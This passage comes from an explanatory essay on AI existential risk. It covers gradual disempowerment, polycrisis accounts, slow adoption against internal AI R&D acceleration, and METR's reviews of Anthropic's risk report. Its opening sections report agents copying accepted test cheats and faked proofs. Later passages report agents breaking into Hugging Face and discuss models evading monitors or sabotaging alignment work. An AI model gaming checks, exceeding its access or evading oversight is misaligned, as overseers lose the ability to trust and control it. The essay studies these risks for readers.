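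Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw cheats in the record also cheated. In networks where each agent could see the work of six others, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The habit persisted mainly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

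Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may reflect better alignment training, but Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can spread without either condition. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving mathematical theorems and sharing accepted proofs in a library. One agent found a way to make unproven statements pass the automatic check, and its fraudulent proofs went into the library. Other agents learned from them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

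A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often a large group will break the rules. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% given the same warning when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted or rejected.

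## Can gradual adoption end human control without a takeover?

In gradual disempowerment, people would hand power to AI themselves until economies, states and culture no longer depended on humans, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face took power that nobody had given them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case that this gradual process could be an existential catastrophe. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience.

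### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
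3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Misalignment in one system makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

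The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A dictator who ignores public opinion still needs soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, and so has to keep enough of them alive and willing to work. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". The claim is plausible but hard to test, because no society has managed without human labour.

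Even if no AI system seeks power, competition pushes employers to replace people with AI, just as it pushes firms and armies to stop waiting for human approval. AI can also be cheaper than human workers for reasons unrelated to skill, since employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. People may even stop training for jobs before AI can do them. If students expect AI to do accounting in ten years, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then need AI more.

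### The economy, culture and the state

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. If AI took over the work, people would lose their wages and, without a great deal of redistribution, most of their influence as customers.

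Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the first, people stay comfortable or grow richer while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards ends that have little to do with people. In the second, people struggle to meet basic needs. For example, AI operations might outbid them for land and energy, making food expensive while entertainment was almost free.

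The argument about culture assumes that ideas and customs spread and compete. A movement that told its followers to stop eating would not last long, because they would die. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for people. The nearest real example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, later models were trained on them, and several unrelated models now slip into the same character with a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

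States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens influence. Automation that would make a coup easier would also help the police prevent riots. Kulveit and colleagues think that citizens could therefore lose their influence even if nobody tried to seize power.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion and taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. Twenty years later, the tax rates are unchanged and AI has tripled national income, but total wages have halved. All the figures are invented.

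| Billions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 60 | 405 |
| Total tax | 240 | 495 |
| Tax lost if wages fall by a fifth | 36 (15%) | 18 (4%) |
| Tax lost if a fifth of profits move abroad | 12 (5%) | 81 (16%) |

The government can now pay households $250 billion a year and still have slightly more left than it used to collect. Households get $460 billion from wages and payments after tax, up from $420 billion in wages. They are better off, but the government has much less reason to care whether they are healthy, educated or cooperative. It has more reason to please the owners of AI companies, who can threaten to leave. It has also gained economic power over households, because it supplies over half of what they live on.

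Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. Norway has a lot of oil money and is still a democracy, so the effect isn't automatic. But even the richest oil state needs human police and officials, and a state run largely by AI might not.

Citizens could still vote the government out, because the right to vote doesn't depend on paying tax. For the argument to work, elections must also lose much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen as politicians come to rely on AI to suggest laws, write them and explain what existing ones mean.

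### How one loss speeds up the others

The owners in this example could spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Looser rules would bring them more profit, and a public used to AI companions and AI news might see little reason to object.

Remedies can also move the problem from one part of society to another. The $250 billion protects people's incomes but makes people depend on the state's goodwill. A state that polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would make the state more responsive to what they want, including what AI-made culture has persuaded them to want.

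The links between these systems can also help people, though. Voters can make a government tax companies, and a government can pay for good journalism. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these links favour human values no more than any other values, and that each system separately faces an incentive to replace people. Their prediction depends on whether that incentive is stronger than people's wish to keep their influence, which they don't estimate.

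### American pay in 2026

Labour's share of income is an obvious early indicator, since the theory implies that it will eventually fall towards zero. In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60% for labour's share also counts the work of the self-employed, so the gap between the two figures does not represent a ten-point fall.

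A decline in labor's share of income fits the theory but could have many other causes. Profits can grow faster than pay during an investment boom, or when companies face less competition, without AI replacing anyone. Americans still use generative AI for only a small part of their working hours, and few executives have seen it affect employment at their firms, so it probably explains little of the decline so far.

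Even if AI did cause a fall in labour's share of income, the fall might not last. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could raise the demand for human work by making people more productive or by creating new tasks, though workers may take time to learn them. A lower labour share also only moves income from workers to owners, who are human, so it is better evidence of growing inequality than of humanity losing control.

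Wages would be a worse indicator than labour's share. In a model Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so good pay today would not show whether their theory is right.

### Collapse and polycrisis

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might work very well but no longer serve people. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, institutions break down instead.

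She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, spread surveillance through democracies, made pathogens easier to engineer and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices. Society survives each problem, but with less money, trust and spare capacity. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any official source, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

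Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that survivors could never rebuild, which an existential catastrophe requires.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, calls his version a polycrisis, a set of crises that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose hospitals have 100 spare beds. They could handle a cyberattack that fills 60 beds or an outbreak that fills 70, but if both happened in the same week, 30 patients would have no bed.

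Bales assumes that no country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow with help from AI, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He argues that even then, AI could weaken society's ability to deal with problems in general. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, and repeated emergencies could exhaust governments. Rich people could buy protection from the harms and so do little about them, while disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what was wrong.

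| Account | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | People permanently lose influence and may die out, though institutions may still work |
| Kasirzadeh | Many harms wear down society's ability to recover | A shock causes an irreversible collapse |
| Bales | Each harm makes society worse at handling the others | Extreme power concentration, loss of control to many competing AI systems, or AI takeover |

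Bales describes a loss of control to competing AI systems that is similar to gradual disempowerment, except that crises speed it up. He also thinks a takeover would be easier in a society already in crisis, because AI systems would start with more power and people would be slower to notice and respond.

Kasirzadeh and Bales would expect more frequent and more serious failures in the years before the catastrophe. Under gradual disempowerment, those years could instead look like a golden age, with less crime and rapid growth. A long calm period would therefore be some evidence against an approaching collapse but very little against gradual disempowerment.

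Bales says he focuses on how things could go wrong. In footnotes, he acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, that AI might make governments more capable, and that a polycrisis might make people more wary of a takeover.

### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that corrective effects of this kind could change the outcome. He mainly disputes the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, which he says include only positive feedback (which reinforces a change) and omit negative feedback (which restrains it). In their accounts, society then slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds historically and sociologically implausible.

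He traces the mistake to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He compares an invention to an open door that people can decide whether to go through, an image he borrows from the historian Alex Roland. He also objects to describing society purely as interacting systems, because this leaves little room for people who disagree, organise and fight.

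Several social processes could interrupt a gradual loss of human control. People react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. They also resist collectively. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for protection from AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

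Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence to AI. Private life could divide people too, as some grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections may soften job losses, China's ruling party can control deployment tightly, and the United States leaves more to companies. Early choices can last a long time, as the width of railway tracks did after a British law set it in 1846. He thinks decisions about open-weight models or training data could have similarly lasting effects. All this makes a single worldwide path to disempowerment less likely.

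His own prediction is a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before anyone has built it. The break might stop or redirect AI development, or it might fail.

Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI, that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before any revolt, and warns that humanity's past success in correcting its mistakes with technology may not continue when the technology is cleverer than people. He gives no probabilities and doesn't say under what conditions each process would prevail, so his paper makes a stronger case that other futures are possible than that disempowerment is unlikely.

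Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues seem to have replied to him directly, but their papers answer part of the criticism. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk shows local recoveries, and she leaves open at what point negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, but think AI would make them all less effective because employers could replace strikers and the police could predict protests.

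Whether they are right depends largely on timing. A strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so action that could win strong protections in the next few years might achieve nothing once AI does most of the work. Jedlička's case is strongest if people become angry while their labor is still needed.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason why people might not resist. They judge cultural change by standards they learned from their culture. If AI slowly altered those standards, people might feel only that their tastes had changed, with no sense of loss to make them resist. This is a real possibility, but it is hard to test because a contented public may or may not have been manipulated. The protests Jedlička lists at least show that many people still notice and object.

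### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described set of rough notes, also objects that the convincing versions of the theory either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, and aligned AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between endless copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Humanity as a whole would keep its influence in this scenario, though most people might lose theirs.

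The people at the top would be especially hard to disempower by accident. A few dozen political leaders and executives would have superhuman advisers who, if truthful, would tell them if they were about to lose control. A group that small, whose members deal with each other repeatedly, should be able to agree to stop. The essay's guess is that, with alignment solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. The essay also argues that a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help.

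Much depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A finance ministry's system might meet the ministry's targets without serving the minister's interests, let alone the public's. People can also keep formal authority long after they lose real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. But the history of the monarchy also supports Jedlička's view, because English kings lost their power through open conflict, with Parliament's side beheading one and driving another out of the country.

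A warning would help only if somebody asked for it, believed it and could act on it together with others. The essay also describes a scenario in which this fails. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of others sell products based on their models. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies supply those. People who use more truthful systems seem self-righteous to others, who ignore them. Cautious people start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Claude users' ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues may be an early sign of this customer preference.

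Gradual adoption could end human control without a takeover only if AI remained moderately misaligned for years, too harmless to seize power but not honest enough to give a clear warning. According to the essay, this probably would not last. Vast numbers of AIs would be working on alignment, and they would probably either solve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case an ordinary takeover would again be a danger.

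In a discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one commenter argues that corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would solve this problem. Corrigibility would keep the off switch working, but people would still have to want to use it and be able to cope with the consequences.

### When would the loss be permanent?

That cost grows with dependence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes public institutions gradually becoming dependent, as the power-grid company did, until people can no longer challenge the decisions at all. In the tax example, a country that gave up AI could lose two-thirds of its national income even if its people still knew how to do all their old jobs. If it acted alone, it would also fall behind its rivals.

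But a very expensive reversal is still possible. A country that kept enough trained people to run its farms, power stations and courts could go back if it was willing to become much poorer. The loss becomes permanent when people who want to go back no longer can, perhaps because AI systems or their owners control the police, the army and the computers that everything runs on. Automating armed force may therefore matter more than automating offices. Kulveit and colleagues say more research is needed to locate such tipping points, so nobody can say how close any country is to one.

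It is also unclear whether a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe if people stayed rich and safe. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and people keep 1% of it. Together they are ten times as rich as before, but AI systems control the other 99%. If that 99% went to ends that mean nothing to people, Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's life got worse.

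*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI might use the resources better, in which case humanity's prospects could improve after it gave up control. Losing control is therefore not an existential catastrophe by itself, but it becomes one if the loss is permanent and the AI systems waste most of what the future could have held. People might not be able to tell in advance which future they were choosing, and they could not change course if they were wrong. Their comfort would also be insecure, because they could not defend it if the systems later found another use for their land and energy.

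### Measuring and preserving human influence

Prosperity could hide people's loss of influence, so Kulveit and colleagues want to measure influence directly. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of companies' major decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The spending measure would capture some of the authority that adoption rates miss. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of popular content that people create and the depth of people's relationships with AI, and for politics, the complexity of new laws and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces.

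Some proposals for preserving human control would limit AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and pay for human work in important sectors. Other proposals would strengthen people's influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws that people can understand without AI, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for the person they represent. Another proposal is to research how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems aligned with human interests, since aligning each system with its own user may not achieve that.

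The tax proposal shows how hard this is, because it would replace lost wages but also make the government depend on AI profits, as in the example. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might leave them less dependent on yearly payments, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

Kasirzadeh would add a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Bales would start by limiting power concentration and protecting society's ability to reason and cooperate. These measures would help against several of the dangers, so the case for them doesn't depend on which account is right.

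Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that companies and countries gain more by evading limits on AI as AI becomes more useful. If only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits to buy time at best, and say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

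## Does slow adoption keep the risk low?

AI can displace people from the economy and the state only if it spreads through both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed most of life but gave people time to adapt. They expect AI's effects to arrive at a pace people can manage, and they think people can remain in control without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough. Thompson (2026) stresses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they don't mean AI is unimportant.

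### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with legal research. Training a new language model is invention, building a research tool for lawyers on top of it is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion tends to be slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their factories around electricity.

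Diffusion is slowest where mistakes can be fatal. The essay's example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical records software, built the tool and found it accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That predicts sepsis well in old records, but it is useless as a warning because the doctor already suspects an infection by then.

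Failures like this make hospitals and regulators demand more evidence before they adopt the next tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to reach the most dangerous uses last. The theory also fits the fact that programmers, who can easily test an agent's code, have delegated a great deal, while most other workers have delegated little.

But medicine is an unusually favourable example, because regulators and courts punish hospitals for careless adoption. An army that expects to lose a war without AI has much less reason to wait for evidence.

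### Limiting power instead of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from what people let it do. A system able to run a power grid can't control the grid until somebody connects it. They would rather limit what systems are allowed to do than try to stop people from building capable ones, because they think restrictions on building would be hard to enforce and would concentrate control in a few companies. Using methods familiar from other engineering, operators can give a system only the access its task needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast.

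They add that nobody would hand an important job to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important ones. This is true of most machines, but it protects less well against a misaligned system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. A good record also persuades people to stop checking, as it did with users of coding agents.

In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser published work on measuring the gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably. That gap makes some of the year's advances easier to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but a computer can check a proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. Hospitals can't check a diagnosis this way. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence of what AI can do, but weak evidence of how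 soon hospitals or ministries will let it make decisions.

### One adopter may be enough

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a catastrophe may need only one adopter, the company that builds the AI. This is the central idea of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in the same month as the essay. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its best systems to speed up its own research, while the public can use only weaker ones.

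Most of the obstacles to adoption are much smaller inside an AI company. The company doesn't have to persuade a customer, pass a medical regulator's tests or retrain a reluctant workforce. Failed experiments cost money but rarely hurt anyone, and because the work happens largely on computers, an agent can try again within the hour.

The process could also speed itself up. Suppose a company takes a year to build its first generation of AI, and each generation makes the research 1.5 times as fast. The second generation then takes eight months and the third just over five, so five generations take about 2.6 years instead of five. But if each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and every generation still takes a year. Much of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improving AI, is about which effect is stronger.

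Narayanan and Kapoor think real-world bottlenecks would stop such a burst. In their view, AI has to learn from use in the world to match people at everything, and better technical design can't replace that experience. They concede that if AI does come to improve itself in this way, their view of AI in general is more likely to be wrong.

Internal deployment can also produce accumulated power. Agents that do a company's research need access to its code, its computing clusters and perhaps the training of their own successors. Staff may come to depend on them, as the grid engineers did. The company's leaders also gain power, because they know what the newest models can do before any government does. Some internal agents have already gained access to systems outside their company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came mostly from a model with no customers, though they lost their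 access within days.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from the company's own use. Few rules cover internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that a compliance framework Anthropic added to its safety policy contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

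### Writing code and choosing experiments

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. We can't infer much about the speed of research from that alone, because the work that AI doesn't speed up still limits the overall pace, and people may also be producing code they would not have bothered with before. Who decides what to build matters more. According to Calvin's list, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called this and similar items ordinary business. The figure is hard to interpret because "leading" a task could mean anything from planning a minor repair to directing a major experiment.

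*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to research judgement. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems like those that AI developers work on. A model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the scores. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

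The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain because there were only eight problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

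The models' final scores are less alarming, because they show no break in the trend and still double about every 14.6 months. Both results can be true when extra computing brings ever smaller gains. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 20 hours of computing and 62 after 40. A model that scores 62 after 20 hours counts as twice as efficient as the expert, though it scores only two points more with the same amount of computing. Efficiency matters a great deal to a company that is short of chips, but it doesn't show that models are finding solutions far beyond what people would find.

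TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't show whether a model can find a good one for itself. Other studies suggest that models are weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

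AI's judgement about safety research may also be lagging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. If AI is good at raising a score but poor at recognising useful safety work, a company that uses it for everything will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, which is the opposite of what differential technological development recommends.

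### How much faster is AI research?

Tests of separate skills can't show how much a whole company has sped up. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 trying to measure this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use.

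According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

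METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to. This is consistent with both TasteVal and the studies of research ideas. People can supply most of the new ideas while AI makes it much quicker to try them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her simple model, a system's capability is the product of training compute and better software, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software's contribution must triple from one to three. To allow for uncertainty,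 Cotra uses a range of two to three times for software progress.

Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If labour has weight *a* in producing it and the computing stays fixed, making software progress *s* times as fast takes *s*^(1/*a*) times as much labour. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, as in the middle row. The other rows show how the result changes with different weights.

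| Weight of labour in software progress | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One-half | 4 times | 9 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Cotra then accounts for the easiest ideas running out sooner, and arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's could easily be half or double that, and METR found in earlier research that people answer such survey questions poorly.

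Even a much smaller speedup would support the argument about a single adopter, because the speedup happened inside one company while only about a quarter of US firms reported using AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The published figures cover well-defined tasks, on which Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve. Faster progress on benchmarks may not mean equally fast progress towards running a company or winning a war.

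### Why METR thought the risk was low

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low as of July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

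The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

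This kind of reassurance does not last long. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be capable of causing one, it has to try, and the safeguards have to fail. Suppose the chances of these are 1%, 5% and 20%, so the total risk is 0.01%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.5%, 50 times as high. To keep the risk at 0.01%, the company would have to make its alignment training or its safeguards 50 times as effective. The chance that the safeguards fail may also rise, since a more capable model may be better at avoiding monitors.

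METR's other reviews of Anthropic relied on the same support. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. But Anthropic's own evidence would not have convinced METR, which relied on later signs that the model couldn't do such research in key fields. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but the margin of safety looked smaller because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

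If research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, a judgement about July's models goes out of date about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Limited capability still protects against the risk while it lasts, but slow adoption elsewhere can't make it last longer, because hospitals and ministries have no say in how quickly a developer improves its models.

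### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the writers of *AI 2027*: Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew partly out of a workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

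They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such AI were built and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. They disagreed about whether a company could build it in a laboratory, as the *AI 2027* group expects, or only through long contact with the real world.

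Some of their shared predictions already look too cautious. They expected that, before strong AGI, AI would speed up research but not dramatically. Anthropic's safety policy describes a doubling of progress due to AI as "dramatically accelerated", and Cotra thinks the company has already reached that doubling. Another prediction was that AI would not work by itself for long periods before strong AGI. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, without seeing the original code. The third was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI made mathematical discoveries in 2026, though people guided some of them.

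This counts against relying on slow diffusion for safety, because the developments *AI 2027* warns about happen before AI begins to spread through the rest of society. It doesn't show that the spread will be fast.

The two groups agreed more on policy than on predictions. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and technology companies. They also agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. That would require companies to tell the public promptly about new capabilities and safety incidents. Anthropic's redactions show how hard this is when the information that would warn the public could also help a competitor.

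*AI 2027* leaves open handing important decisions to AI later, after rigorous proof that it is safe. *AI 2027* also expects controls that don't depend on alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in such controls.

### Slow defences

Slow adoption can also raise existential risk, because the hospitals, utilities and ministries that are slowest to adopt AI are the ones that most need protection. The caution that keeps a faulty sepsis tool out of a hospital may also keep out a good system for detecting new pathogens. Attackers don't face this delay, because they can use tools that usually fail. No hospital would rely on an AI tool that worked one time in 20, but a criminal who used one to try to break into 100 company networks could expect to get into about five.

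Slow adoption adds more risk when research inside AI companies speeds up, because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner but hospitals still take as long as before to approve and install a defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this problem seriously and want governments to make society more resilient. The joint statement describes the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, partly because it helps defenders prepare. AI can spread this way and still be kept away from critical decisions, because many defences need very little authority. For example, a system that flags suspicious DNA orders for a person to check could spread to every supplier within months without having the power to approve orders.

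## Why is the effect so hard to forecast?

Keeping an AI tool out of critical decisions may prevent one disaster, while getting it to defenders quickly may prevent another. Forecasters therefore have to consider how widely people will use a tool together with how much authority it will gain. If they forecast the two separately, they can get both right and still be wrong about whether the tool raises or lowers existential risk.

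### Two correct forecasts and the wrong answer

Suppose a tool would change existential risk by these amounts, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| | Widely used | Few have it |
|---|---|---|
| Only advises | −2 | 0 |
| Gains authority | +1 | +6 |

Forecasters agree that the tool has a 20% chance of gaining authority and a 50% chance of staying in few hands. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 10% (0.2 × 0.5), and the expected change in risk is:

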